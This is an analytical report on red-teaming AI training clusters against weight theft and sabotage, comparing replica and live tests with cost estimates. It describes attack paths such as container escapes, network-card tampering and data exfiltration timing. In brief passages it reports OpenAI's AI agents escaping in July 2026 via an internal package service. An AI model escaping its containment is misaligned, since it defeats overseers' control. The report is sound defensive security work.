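Experts have published lists of the tests they think AI developers should run, and a research company has published what it found when 25 cloud providers let it try out their clusters. Neither kind of evidence directly shows how well a leading developer's own training cluster would resist an attack. The US research organisation RAND accepts in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that developers have security information they can't responsibly share, so a developer that publishes no test report may still have tested its cluster.

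### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers a system should be able to stop, and lists measures for each. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The lists draw on interviews with 32 experts, including eight senior security staff from leading AI companies.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Tests added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Internal reviews |
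| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | External reviews, and rewards for outsiders who report flaws |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Continuous penetration tests, including of the buildings, and attacks by an elite outside red team |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Manual and automated attempts to take the weights out, and attacks on every interface to them |
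| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A search for crucial flaws that nobody has reported |

The lists don't specify whether testers should attack the live system or a replica, but some of the tests suit one better than the other. At level 3, the red team also acts as an insider. This test belongs on the live cluster because what an insider can reach depends on the real accounts and permissions. Testers can use a component test bed to look for unknown flaws in a scheduler or a network card. Level 4 also requires compliance with the "High" standards of FedRAMP, which prefers tests in production.

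RAND covers only the theft of weights, not sabotage, so a developer could pass every test in the table without knowing whether an intruder could alter a checkpoint.

The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but not about the top two. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Someone who holds the second view would learn little from a red team's failure to break in, because no red team has a state's resources.

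Many of the experts also believed that organisations had already adopted many of the measures, especially at the lower levels. Their opinion was about organisations in general and was not based on an inspection of AI developers.

RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), applies the same approach to the methods that make AI models better. It identifies 44 ways to steal these insights. A thief could pick up some of them from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, so a test of the cluster covers only part of the risk, whether it is run on a replica, a cyber range or the live system.

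### A draft standard for the highest level

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, wants AI developers to be able to reach RAND's fifth security level by 2028 or 2029. It published its first draft requirements in March 2026 as *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). Contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, but the draft says that contributing doesn't imply endorsement. Their involvement also doesn't show that either company's clusters meet the requirements.

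The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chip features. These measures would cut the training network off from all outside networks and keep the weights in separate "enclaves" inside it. Hardware would limit how fast data can leave an enclave, so that stealing a large model would take too long to be practical.

The draft requires tests of whether data can be taken out, but the developer decides how often they happen. It has no separate requirement for red-teaming and doesn't specify where any test should take place. Later versions will add more controls.

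The speed limit would be easy to test on the live cluster. The Task Force has yet to set the limit, but at 1 megabit per second, a 2-terabyte checkpoint would take 185 days to leave. Testers could send dummy data for an hour and check that no more than 450 megabytes got through. The main drawback is that the test would use the enclave's whole outgoing allowance for that hour, so ordinary results would have to wait. The same test on a replica would show that this type of device works, but not that engineers have installed one on every live connection. Neither test would cover theft on a physical disk, which the draft allows staff to use for large transfers.

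Developers would also test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, checking, for instance, that a chip rejects firmware without a valid signature. This component test works well for finding a design fault that every chip shares, but it is much weaker against tampering with a few chips. If a spy had altered 10 accelerators out of 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 10% chance of including any of them.

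Some of the other rules would make it hard for outside testers to run a secret red-team exercise. Visitors without the highest clearance need a constant escort, who logs what they do, and an enclave runs only software that staff have tested and signed. The testers might instead start from a stolen employee account or try their tools on a replica.

The attackers expected in the draft have budgets of up to $1 billion and the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people working for years. The five testers in the earlier example cost $1.3 million for six months, so these attackers could spend about 770 times as much. If the testers failed to get in, that would be little evidence that these attackers would fail too.

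The draft also lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

### A mock data centre

The SL5 Task Force is building prototypes of a level 5 data centre with leading AI developers, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, an undated page from the research training programme MATS. The task force is recruiting people to test the physical security of the components and to develop methods for red-teaming at this level.

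The prototype comes before the system it represents, whereas most replicas copy an existing one. Red teams could therefore use it to find design mistakes while they are still cheap to correct. A developer that later builds its own data centre would have to check which parts match the prototype before relying on the results. The developer's staff, accounts and suppliers' connections would all be different.

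### Proposals for outside testers

Recent proposals, including the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), ask for tougher tests by outsiders. The agenda lists specifications for elite red-teaming as a priority, which suggests that the field hasn't yet agreed what such a test should involve.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that security audits of AI companies include active attacks and not rely only on checklists. Its examples of good practice include CBEST and TIBER-EU, which test banks' live systems, but also general guides to penetration testing, so the list doesn't imply that audits must test live systems.

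*AI Integrity* (2026) covers sabotage, which RAND left out. It proposes that the US government pay expert teams to try to compromise AI systems at leading developers. By the third year, the exercises could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts or those designated as critical infrastructure. Qualified testers may be hard to find, because ordinary red teams know how to break into computer networks but seldom know how to attack machine learning, while specialists in attacking models may lack the skills of a state's hackers.

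A team trying to sabotage a model would also need permission to do more than a team trying to steal one. Testers can copy out a dummy checkpoint without affecting the real training run, but sabotage requires changing something. They could show on the live cluster that they can alter a file set aside for the purpose, then alter the training data on a replica to see whether anybody notices.

US government guidance is at an early stage. NIST published a first draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* in July 2026 and took comments until September 25. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, the law firm Wiley expects that the final version may be incorporated into procurement rules and contracts. That would give developers that want federal business a reason to follow it.

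Such rules are hard to write partly because stopping work on a cluster wastes computing time. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* says this loss complicates decisions about containing an attack and recovering from it. It adds that monitoring methods from ordinary offices may not handle the amount of data that AI systems move. A rule that allowed recovery tests on a small replica would avoid both problems, but the tests would show little about whether the live cluster could recover.

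### Tests of a model's hacking skill

The UK's AI Security Institute uses cyber ranges in the newer sense, to measure how far AI agents get in attacks that take many steps. SpecterOps designed and built ranges for this research and advertises them as large enough to challenge experienced professionals (SpecterOps, 2026).

Completing an attack on a range doesn't show that an agent could break into its developer's cluster, which may have better or different defences. The result still helps the developer decide how skilled its red team should be, because attackers may soon use an equally capable model.

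### Tests of 32 rented clusters

Direct evidence from real clusters comes from SemiAnalysis, a research company that rates "neoclouds", the newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes tests of 32 clusters at 25 providers between April and July 2026. The testers mostly had ordinary customer access, and they also interviewed providers and their users.

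The testers looked for publicly known weaknesses, in some cases more than three years old, and found many. Some software was at least two years out of date. On some machines, a customer could break out of a container and gain full control of the system underneath. Some networks and storage systems didn't properly separate customers. On one cluster, the testers could see the names of 532 machines and other endpoints, including some that belonged to other customers, and they stopped there.

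Another provider stored all its customers' monitoring data together. Each customer's dashboard was supposed to show only that customer's data, but the credential behind it could read everyone's. The testers could see how heavily banks, research institutions and a national intelligence agency were using their machines. The provider had given SemiAnalysis a cluster to test, but nothing suggests that the other customers had agreed to take part.

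In the most serious case, several weaknesses together would have let one customer run programs in another's part of the cluster. The provider had let customers share the programs that controlled the cluster, against the software maker's advice, and had left software out of date and network rules too loose. The testers built a working attack in an afternoon, and the provider gave them a second account so that they could demonstrate it without touching anyone else's. The provider took months to fix the problem.

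A replica might have revealed the old software but would probably have missed the leaks, which involved other customers' machines and data. A provider's test copy with a single made-up customer contains no other customers' machines or data.

At several providers, the team broke out of a container into a virtual machine but didn't try to break out of that too. The virtual machine may have protected the other customers.

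Nanos and colleagues don't report how many providers had each weakness. They describe taking control across customers at one of the 25 providers (4%). Even if the 25 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would be 0.1% to 20%. They may also have missed cases, because they began with basic version checks and only later moved to full security audits.

The clusters tested may also not be typical. One provider explained a missing network key by saying that its cluster hadn't finished commissioning and that staff had rushed to hand it over, so its paying customers may have had better protection. Other providers may have taken extra care because they knew SemiAnalysis would rate them. Microsoft's Azure, which has one of SemiAnalysis's higher ratings, did much better on security in one environment than in another. If two live environments from the same provider can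 differ that much, a developer can't assume that a replica will match either of them without checking.

SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in the findings because it sells research on the industry, and the article promotes its ratings and free testing tool. When some providers were slow or hostile, it told their customers and investors about the problems. But it gave each provider 90 days to respond, and in every case it either received written confirmation of a repair or checked the repair itself. One provider's marketing team asked SemiAnalysis to remove a finding from an earlier round, arguing that the wording could hurt the brand and that engineers had since fixed the fault, but didn't deny that the fault had existed.

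### How far this applies to the largest developers

Nanos and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the companies that rent from neoclouds. Unlike most customers, these leading developers rent whole machines without the provider's shared software, and they generally give the provider's staff only read access. Most of the leaks between containers on a shared server therefore wouldn't affect them.

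A weakness in network cards could particularly affect AI developers' clusters. Many AI servers have a network card with its own processor and operating system, which providers use to keep customers apart. By default, the card accepts changes from the server's administrator, and a customer who rents the whole server is its administrator. A malicious customer could alter the card, and the next customer would receive a server that looked new but still had the altered card, because wiping the disks doesn't undo the change.

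In early checks at a handful of providers, SemiAnalysis found at least one server with this setting but no cards that had been tampered with. Testing a replica with new cards would not reveal such tampering. To rule it out, the developer would have to inspect the cards in the servers it receives, or get the provider to reinstall the cards' software between customers.

The largest developers' own mistakes are harder to see from outside. OpenAI's became known because its AI agents escaped in July 2026. Nanos and colleagues date the first attack on the internal package service to May 8, about eight weeks before staff took the service offline.

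## How can replica and live tests be combined?

Meta needed both a replica and the real cluster to find the faults in its system for restarting one group of machines at a time. Its engineers couldn't regularly run tests on 100,000 GPUs, so they replaced the GPU parts of the software with stand-ins that run on ordinary processors. According to Salpekar and colleagues, this emulation showed that the groups would take 9 seconds to agree on which of them were healthy. The engineers cut this to 0.7 seconds, and the groups later took the same time on the real cluster.

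They then shut down one of 12 groups on the real cluster, and the 3-minute stall mentioned earlier was twice as long as it should have been. Software that prevents sudden changes in power use added 45 seconds, and a bug added another 45. The emulation had evidently revealed neither problem.

Meta was testing reliability, but a developer can divide a security test the same way, using a replica for some parts and the live cluster for others.

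### Six options, from a test bench to a surprise attack

The options below are ordered roughly from least to most risky for a training run. The costs are for the imaginary cluster of 100,000 accelerators at $2.50 an hour each.

| Option | What it adds | What it can't show | Cost in accelerator time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component test on one server | Whether a program or device has a flaw | Whether an intruder could reach it | $20 an hour |
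| Destructive attack on a replica with 1,000 accelerators | What happens when an attack runs to the end | Anything the builders failed to copy | $2,500 an hour |
| Test of the real cluster before it opens or between runs | Recovery at full size on the real equipment | How defenders cope during ordinary work | Up to $250,000 an hour |
| Attack on a reserved part of the live cluster | The live accounts, storage and monitoring | Effects that need the whole cluster | $640 an hour for 256 accelerators |
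| Passive checks during training | The settings in force that day | Whether an attack that relies on them would work | Almost nothing, or $250 an hour for each 0.1% of lost speed |
| Limited, unannounced attack during training | Whether defenders notice and respond on an ordinary day | Anything the rules forbid, such as real sabotage | Nothing if all goes well, $250,000 for a one-hour stop |

Destructive tests can be very cheap. *Fault Tolerant Llama*, a blog post from the team behind PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning toolkit, describes training a small model on 300 borrowed GPUs while a script repeatedly shut down groups of them. The first run had 1,100 failures in about 19 hours but still reached 81% of its normal efficiency. At $2.50 an hour per GPU, it would have cost about $14,000, as much as the imaginary cluster costs to run for three and a half minutes.

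In a second run, failures came at random, every 15 seconds on average, so some hit servers that were still starting up. Efficiency fell to 13%, but the model kept improving. However, the script stopped machines cleanly through the scheduler, so these runs don't show how the software would handle a server that an intruder controls.

Testing the whole cluster between training runs is safe for the training but expensive if it delays the next run. Before the cluster opens, the red team may be able to test it while installers finish other jobs, without using extra accelerator time. But the settings may change before training begins.

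Passive checks that only read information can put very little load on a live cluster. Wan and colleagues report that ByteDance's software checks the network, GPUs and operating systems every few seconds without putting any load on the GPUs. A developer could read firewall rules and software versions in a similar way. It should try each checking program on a few spare servers first, because the diagnostic program that slowed ByteDance's GPUs was also only meant to inspect them.

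### Chaos engineering

Companies that run large internet services have long experimented on their live systems. In chaos engineering, their engineers deliberately cause faults, within set limits, to find out whether the system keeps working.

*Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) sets out four principles from the authors' work at Netflix. Engineers should predict how a fault will affect the system's normal output, cause faults of a kind that really happen, run these experiments in production, and automate them so that they keep running. At Netflix, this output is the number of videos that users start each second. Engineers cause a fault for one small group of users, leave a similar group alone, and compare the two.

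Netflix could not reproduce its whole system for testing. Even if it could, its engineers would want to experiment in production, because simulated customers behave differently from real ones. Some failures also arise only when services interact. For example, an overloaded server may respond so slowly that requests pile up in another program's memory until that program crashes.

Netflix's engineers simulate some faults instead of causing them. They can't switch off one of Amazon's regional groups of data centres, so once a month they redirect customers as though a region had failed. They repeat their experiments because old results become less reliable as they change the system.

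*Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a statement last updated in 2019, also requires experimenters to minimise the "blast radius", the part of the system that an experiment can harm. The O'Reilly book chapter *Minimize Blast Radius* points out that the Chernobyl disaster began with a test of backup power for the reactor's coolant pumps. A training cluster can't cause a comparable disaster, but its cooling is still a poor choice for the first experiments.

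A red team can use these methods, but they have two limitations. Surviving random faults is weak evidence of security, because the faults don't adapt to a defence as an intruder does. The disruption is also harder to contain, since a fault in one server of a synchronous training job stops all the others, whereas Netflix can disrupt 1% of its users without affecting the rest.

Newer training systems reduce the second problem. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a method where groups of chips train separately and send their weights to a central program, which continues without any group that has failed. The researchers trained models on about a thousand real chips while simulating failures among up to millions of chips. With 150,000 simulated chips that each failed about once a year, 16 separate groups spent 99%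 of their time on useful work, compared with 88% for one large group.

This limits the damage from a crash but not from altered data. The central program weights each group's contribution by how much data the group has processed, not by whether the data is correct, so if a red team altered one group's training data, the effects would spread to the shared model.

### Reserving part of the live cluster

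*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes how Netflix sets aside a small part of its live system for testing. In the paper's example, a service runs on 180 servers. Netflix's software creates two small copies of the service with two servers each, gives both the live service's settings and sends 1% of users to each. It then causes a fault in only one copy. If both get slower, the fault probably isn't the cause.

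A developer could take 32 servers out of ordinary use and run the same small training job on two groups of 16. The red team would attack one group and leave the other alone. Both groups would use the live identity system, storage and monitoring, so nobody would have to copy permissions and risk missing one. But an attack on those shared services could still stop the main training job, so the test's rules must protect them.

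Where the main job already runs in separate groups, the developer could withdraw a whole group instead. One of Meta's 12 groups has 8,192 GPUs, which cost about $20,500 an hour at the assumed price, and training can continue on the other 11. When a group rejoins, it copies the current weights from the others, which overwrites any changes to its own. Malware would remain on the servers, so staff would have to rebuild them before the group rejoined. Meta's job also stalled for about 100 seconds when a group came back.

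### Safeguards for live tests

The most important safeguard is a fresh checkpoint that staff have verified. Meta normally saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, or about every half hour. Each checkpoint contains the model's weights, the optimizer state, and each GPU's position in the training data. Staff should check that all three are present, because a job restarted without the data positions could skip or repeat data.

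Saving an extra checkpoint costs little. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* models checkpoints for Llama 3.1 that take 2.5 seconds each, and 2.5 seconds on the imaginary cluster cost about $170. Staff should keep the extra checkpoint where no account on the cluster can change it. Removing the stolen account's permission to alter checkpoints would also protect them, but then the test wouldn't show what a real thief could do with the account.

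Staff also need to know that the job will restart. During planned restarts, ByteDance's engineers sometimes go back several steps and check that the training loss matches the earlier values exactly. Repeating five 20-second steps would cost the imaginary cluster about $7,000. A developer can run this check at a restart it has already planned, then begin the test once the job is running normally again.

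An unplanned failure is a poor time for a live attack, even though the job has already stopped. Staff are busy, and they would have to work out whether any new problem came from the original fault or the red team. Netflix bans experiments while it is moving customers away from a region in trouble. ByteDance does use these stops for minor code changes, which it holds back until the next failure because the job will be stopped then anyway.

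The rules of engagement should list what is off limits, in particular:

- real checkpoints and training data, which testers may read only if the developer agrees and must never change
- power, cooling and building controls
- other people's jobs and files
- the cloud provider's own systems, unless the provider has agreed in writing

One named person must be able to stop the test at any moment, and a deputy must cover that person's breaks. Software should also stop the test if training slows by more than an agreed amount. Netflix found that its ordinary monitoring data could be five minutes old, so it built a feed that updates every second during experiments. Five minutes of stopped training would cost the imaginary cluster about $21,000.

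Netflix also runs its experiments only on weekdays between 9 and 5, when engineers are there to help. Security tests limited to those hours would never show how the night shift responds. The developer can run some tests at night if the person who can stop them is awake and on duty.

The control team needs a quick way to tell the red team from a real intruder. Before they start, testers can record each action and the machine they will use in a log that is outside the cluster and that the defenders can't read. If an alert matches nothing in the log, the control team stops the test and tells the defenders to treat the alert as real. Setting the monitoring software to ignore the testers' machines would be a mistake, because the software would also ignore a real intruder using them.

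After the test, testers remove their files and accounts, and staff change any passwords the testers obtained. Staff then compare the cluster's settings with a snapshot taken beforehand and rebuild any server the testers fully controlled.

### Joining live and simulated parts

Sometimes a red team needs the result of a step that is too dangerous to take on the live cluster. The military has the same problem in exercises that combine real headquarters with a cyber range. In a 2015 MIT Lincoln Laboratory report, *Operational Exercise Integration Recommendations for DoD Cyber Ranges*, Hwang and Bush explain that an attack on the range should affect the people in the exercise without harming their real systems.

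Nobody had demonstrated a technical way to pass effects between the two sides, so exercises relied on "white carding", in which a person watches what happens on one side and asks for the effect to be simulated on the other. Hwang and Bush call for research into how quickly, and in how much detail, effects must cross. They also want range staff to be able to replace unimportant parts with simple simulations, because otherwise the whole range has to be as detailed as its most demanding part.

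Weapons tests already combine simulated and live parts. In *Test and Evaluation Resources*, DOT&E asks for better ways to combine live aircraft and ground systems with modelled weapons. It supports improving "Link-Inject-to-Live" and "Synthetic-Inject-to-Live", two methods of adding simulated threats to live tests. The chapter doesn't report how realistic these threats seem to crews.

On a training cluster, white carding could replace exploiting the scheduler bug on the live system. The red team stops just before it would use the bug and tries the attack on a replica instead. If the attack works there and the live cluster's settings match the replica's, an administrator waits as long as the attack took, then gives the team's live account access to a dummy checkpoint. The team continues the live test from there.

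An attack on the replica's scheduler would leave no trace in the live monitoring system. Staff could copy the log entries from the replica, change the names and times, and add them to the live feed. This is the closest equivalent to adding a simulated threat to a live military test. Staff would learn whether defenders act on the entries, but not whether the live sensors would have recorded the attack. They must list the false entries in a separate record so that nobody later mistakes them for evidence of a real break-in.

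A third way to combine the two could be to use simulated GPUs with real supporting services, as Meta did in its emulation. Its engineers tested the scheduling, storage and logging services that training depends on. Security testers could use a similar setup to reproduce the earlier example, in which a restart overloads the identity system.

A permanent network connection between the replica and the live cluster would make all this faster. It would also give an attack a way out of the replica, as OpenAI's package service did. Having a person approve and enter each result is slower but much safer.

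### A test plan for the stolen account

The theft in the earlier example has several steps, and the developer can test each one on the replica or the live system, depending on which gives good evidence at an acceptable risk.

| Link | Where to test it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Live cluster | It depends on the real account's settings, and logging in is unlikely to do harm |
| Movement through the scheduler bug | Replica, then a check of the live settings | A failed attempt could stop the training run |
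| Storage access | Live cluster, with a dummy checkpoint | Forgotten permissions are hard to copy |
| Data leaving | Live cluster, with a limit on speed | The real routes and firewall rules matter |
| Detection | Live cluster, without warning the defenders | It depends on ordinary traffic and workloads |
| Response | Live cluster up to the decision to stop training, then a replica or the real cluster between runs | A full response could halt the run |

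The developer should run the component and replica tests first and fix the faults they reveal. Otherwise the red team may spend its limited time on the live cluster finding the same faults again.

Most links also need separate tests, so that staff can tell which defence failed. But the last three need to be tested together on the live system because each affects the others. At 10 gigabits per second, copying a 2-terabyte checkpoint out of the cluster takes about 27 minutes. Suppose a replica test triggers an alert after 2 minutes, and defenders in a separate drill take 15 minutes to block the account. Added together, these times suggest that defenders would stop the theft after 17 minutes, when 64% of the file had been copied out.

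On the live cluster, the alert might arrive after 12 minutes because the monitoring system is busy. The defenders might then need 20 minutes because the same researcher has several legitimate transfers under way. The whole file would be gone five minutes before they blocked the account.

An intruder can also send the file more slowly, which gives defenders more time but may never set off an alert. The red team should therefore try at least one fast and one slow transfer.

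If recovery software automatically restarts a crashed server, the server may lose evidence before a defender sees it. The team could crash a server in the reserved part to find out whether this happens.

### What separate tests can miss

One objection to this kind of plan is that failures may occur between the parts of a chain, and the evidence supports this objection. Meta's extra 45 seconds came from the way a failed group of GPUs interacted with the power controls. At the federal agency that CISA tested, administrators noticed strange activity but never told the security staff.

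Separate tests can also make the defences look stronger than they are. Suppose tests correctly show that each of four steps in an attack has a 20% chance of being noticed. If the chances are independent, defenders have a 59% chance of noticing at least one step. But if all four depend on one logging system that works properly only 20% of the time, the chance of noticing any step is still 20%.

Tests can overlap, with one covering sign-in and movement and the next covering movement and storage access. Each starts with exactly the account, rights and network address that the previous one produced. This should reveal many problems between neighbouring links, but not a fault that affects several distant ones, such as one in the shared logging system. At least one test should therefore follow the whole path on the live cluster, with white carding for the scheduler bug.

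Even then, the developer has tested only one path in full. Other paths may fail in different places, so the next joint test can use a different one.

### When a live test is worth the risk

Before calculating anything, a developer should rule out a test that could harm outsiders who haven't agreed to it, or cause damage it couldn't recover from. For other tests, it can compare the value of the evidence with the cost. A live test is worth running if

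q × L > D + T

Here q is the chance that the test finds a weakness that cheaper tests would miss, and L is the expected loss if nobody repairs that weakness. D is the expected damage from the test, and T is the planned cost of people and accelerator time. The rule assumes that staff repair what the test finds, and it assigns no value to the reassurance of finding nothing.

**A cluster in the middle of a run.** In the earlier probability example, there was a 37% chance that a path existed even though the replica test found nothing, and a restricted live test had a 35% chance of finding it, so q is about 13%. If there is a 5% chance that a thief uses the path, and the theft would cost $100 million, L is $5 million and the evidence is worth about $640,000.

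Suppose that, with good safeguards, the test has a 10% chance of stopping the run for an hour and a 0.1% chance of spoiling a day's training. D is then $31,000. Five testers for three weeks cost $150,000, so the total is $181,000 and the test is worth running. It would still be worth running if it also had a 1% chance of ruining a week of training. But if the team only repeated attacks that had already failed on the replica, q would be much lower.

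The rule can also help the team decide whether to include individual steps in the live test. If the scheduler attack has worked on the replica and the live settings match, trying it on the live cluster may raise q by only 1 percentage point, which is worth $50,000. If the attack has a 50% chance of stopping the run for an hour, its expected damage is $125,000, so the team should leave it out.

Suppose nobody has tested a new cluster, there is a 90% chance that it has a path, and an unrestricted team would find that path 70% of the time. If half of what the team finds would have disappeared anyway before the cluster opened, q is about 32% and the evidence is worth $1.6 million. After paying the testers, the developer could justify delaying the opening by almost six hours, but not by a day, which would cost $6 million. The developer should fit the test around the installers' work and wait to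 test detection until people are using the cluster.

If the cluster is rented and half the possible paths go through systems that the provider won't let anyone test, q falls to about 6% and the evidence from testing the rest is worth $320,000. That is still more than the $181,000 the test costs. Permission to test the other half would be worth about another $320,000, so the developer has a good reason to negotiate for it.

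A small developer that rents 1,000 accelerators would lose only $2,500 in a one-hour stop, so most of the cost of a test would be the testers' pay. If L is $1 million, the evidence is worth about $64,000, so a $150,000 test would be too expensive. Two testers could check the live permissions and try one dummy theft in a week for $20,000. That would be worthwhile if they had at least a third of the larger team's chance of finding a weakness.
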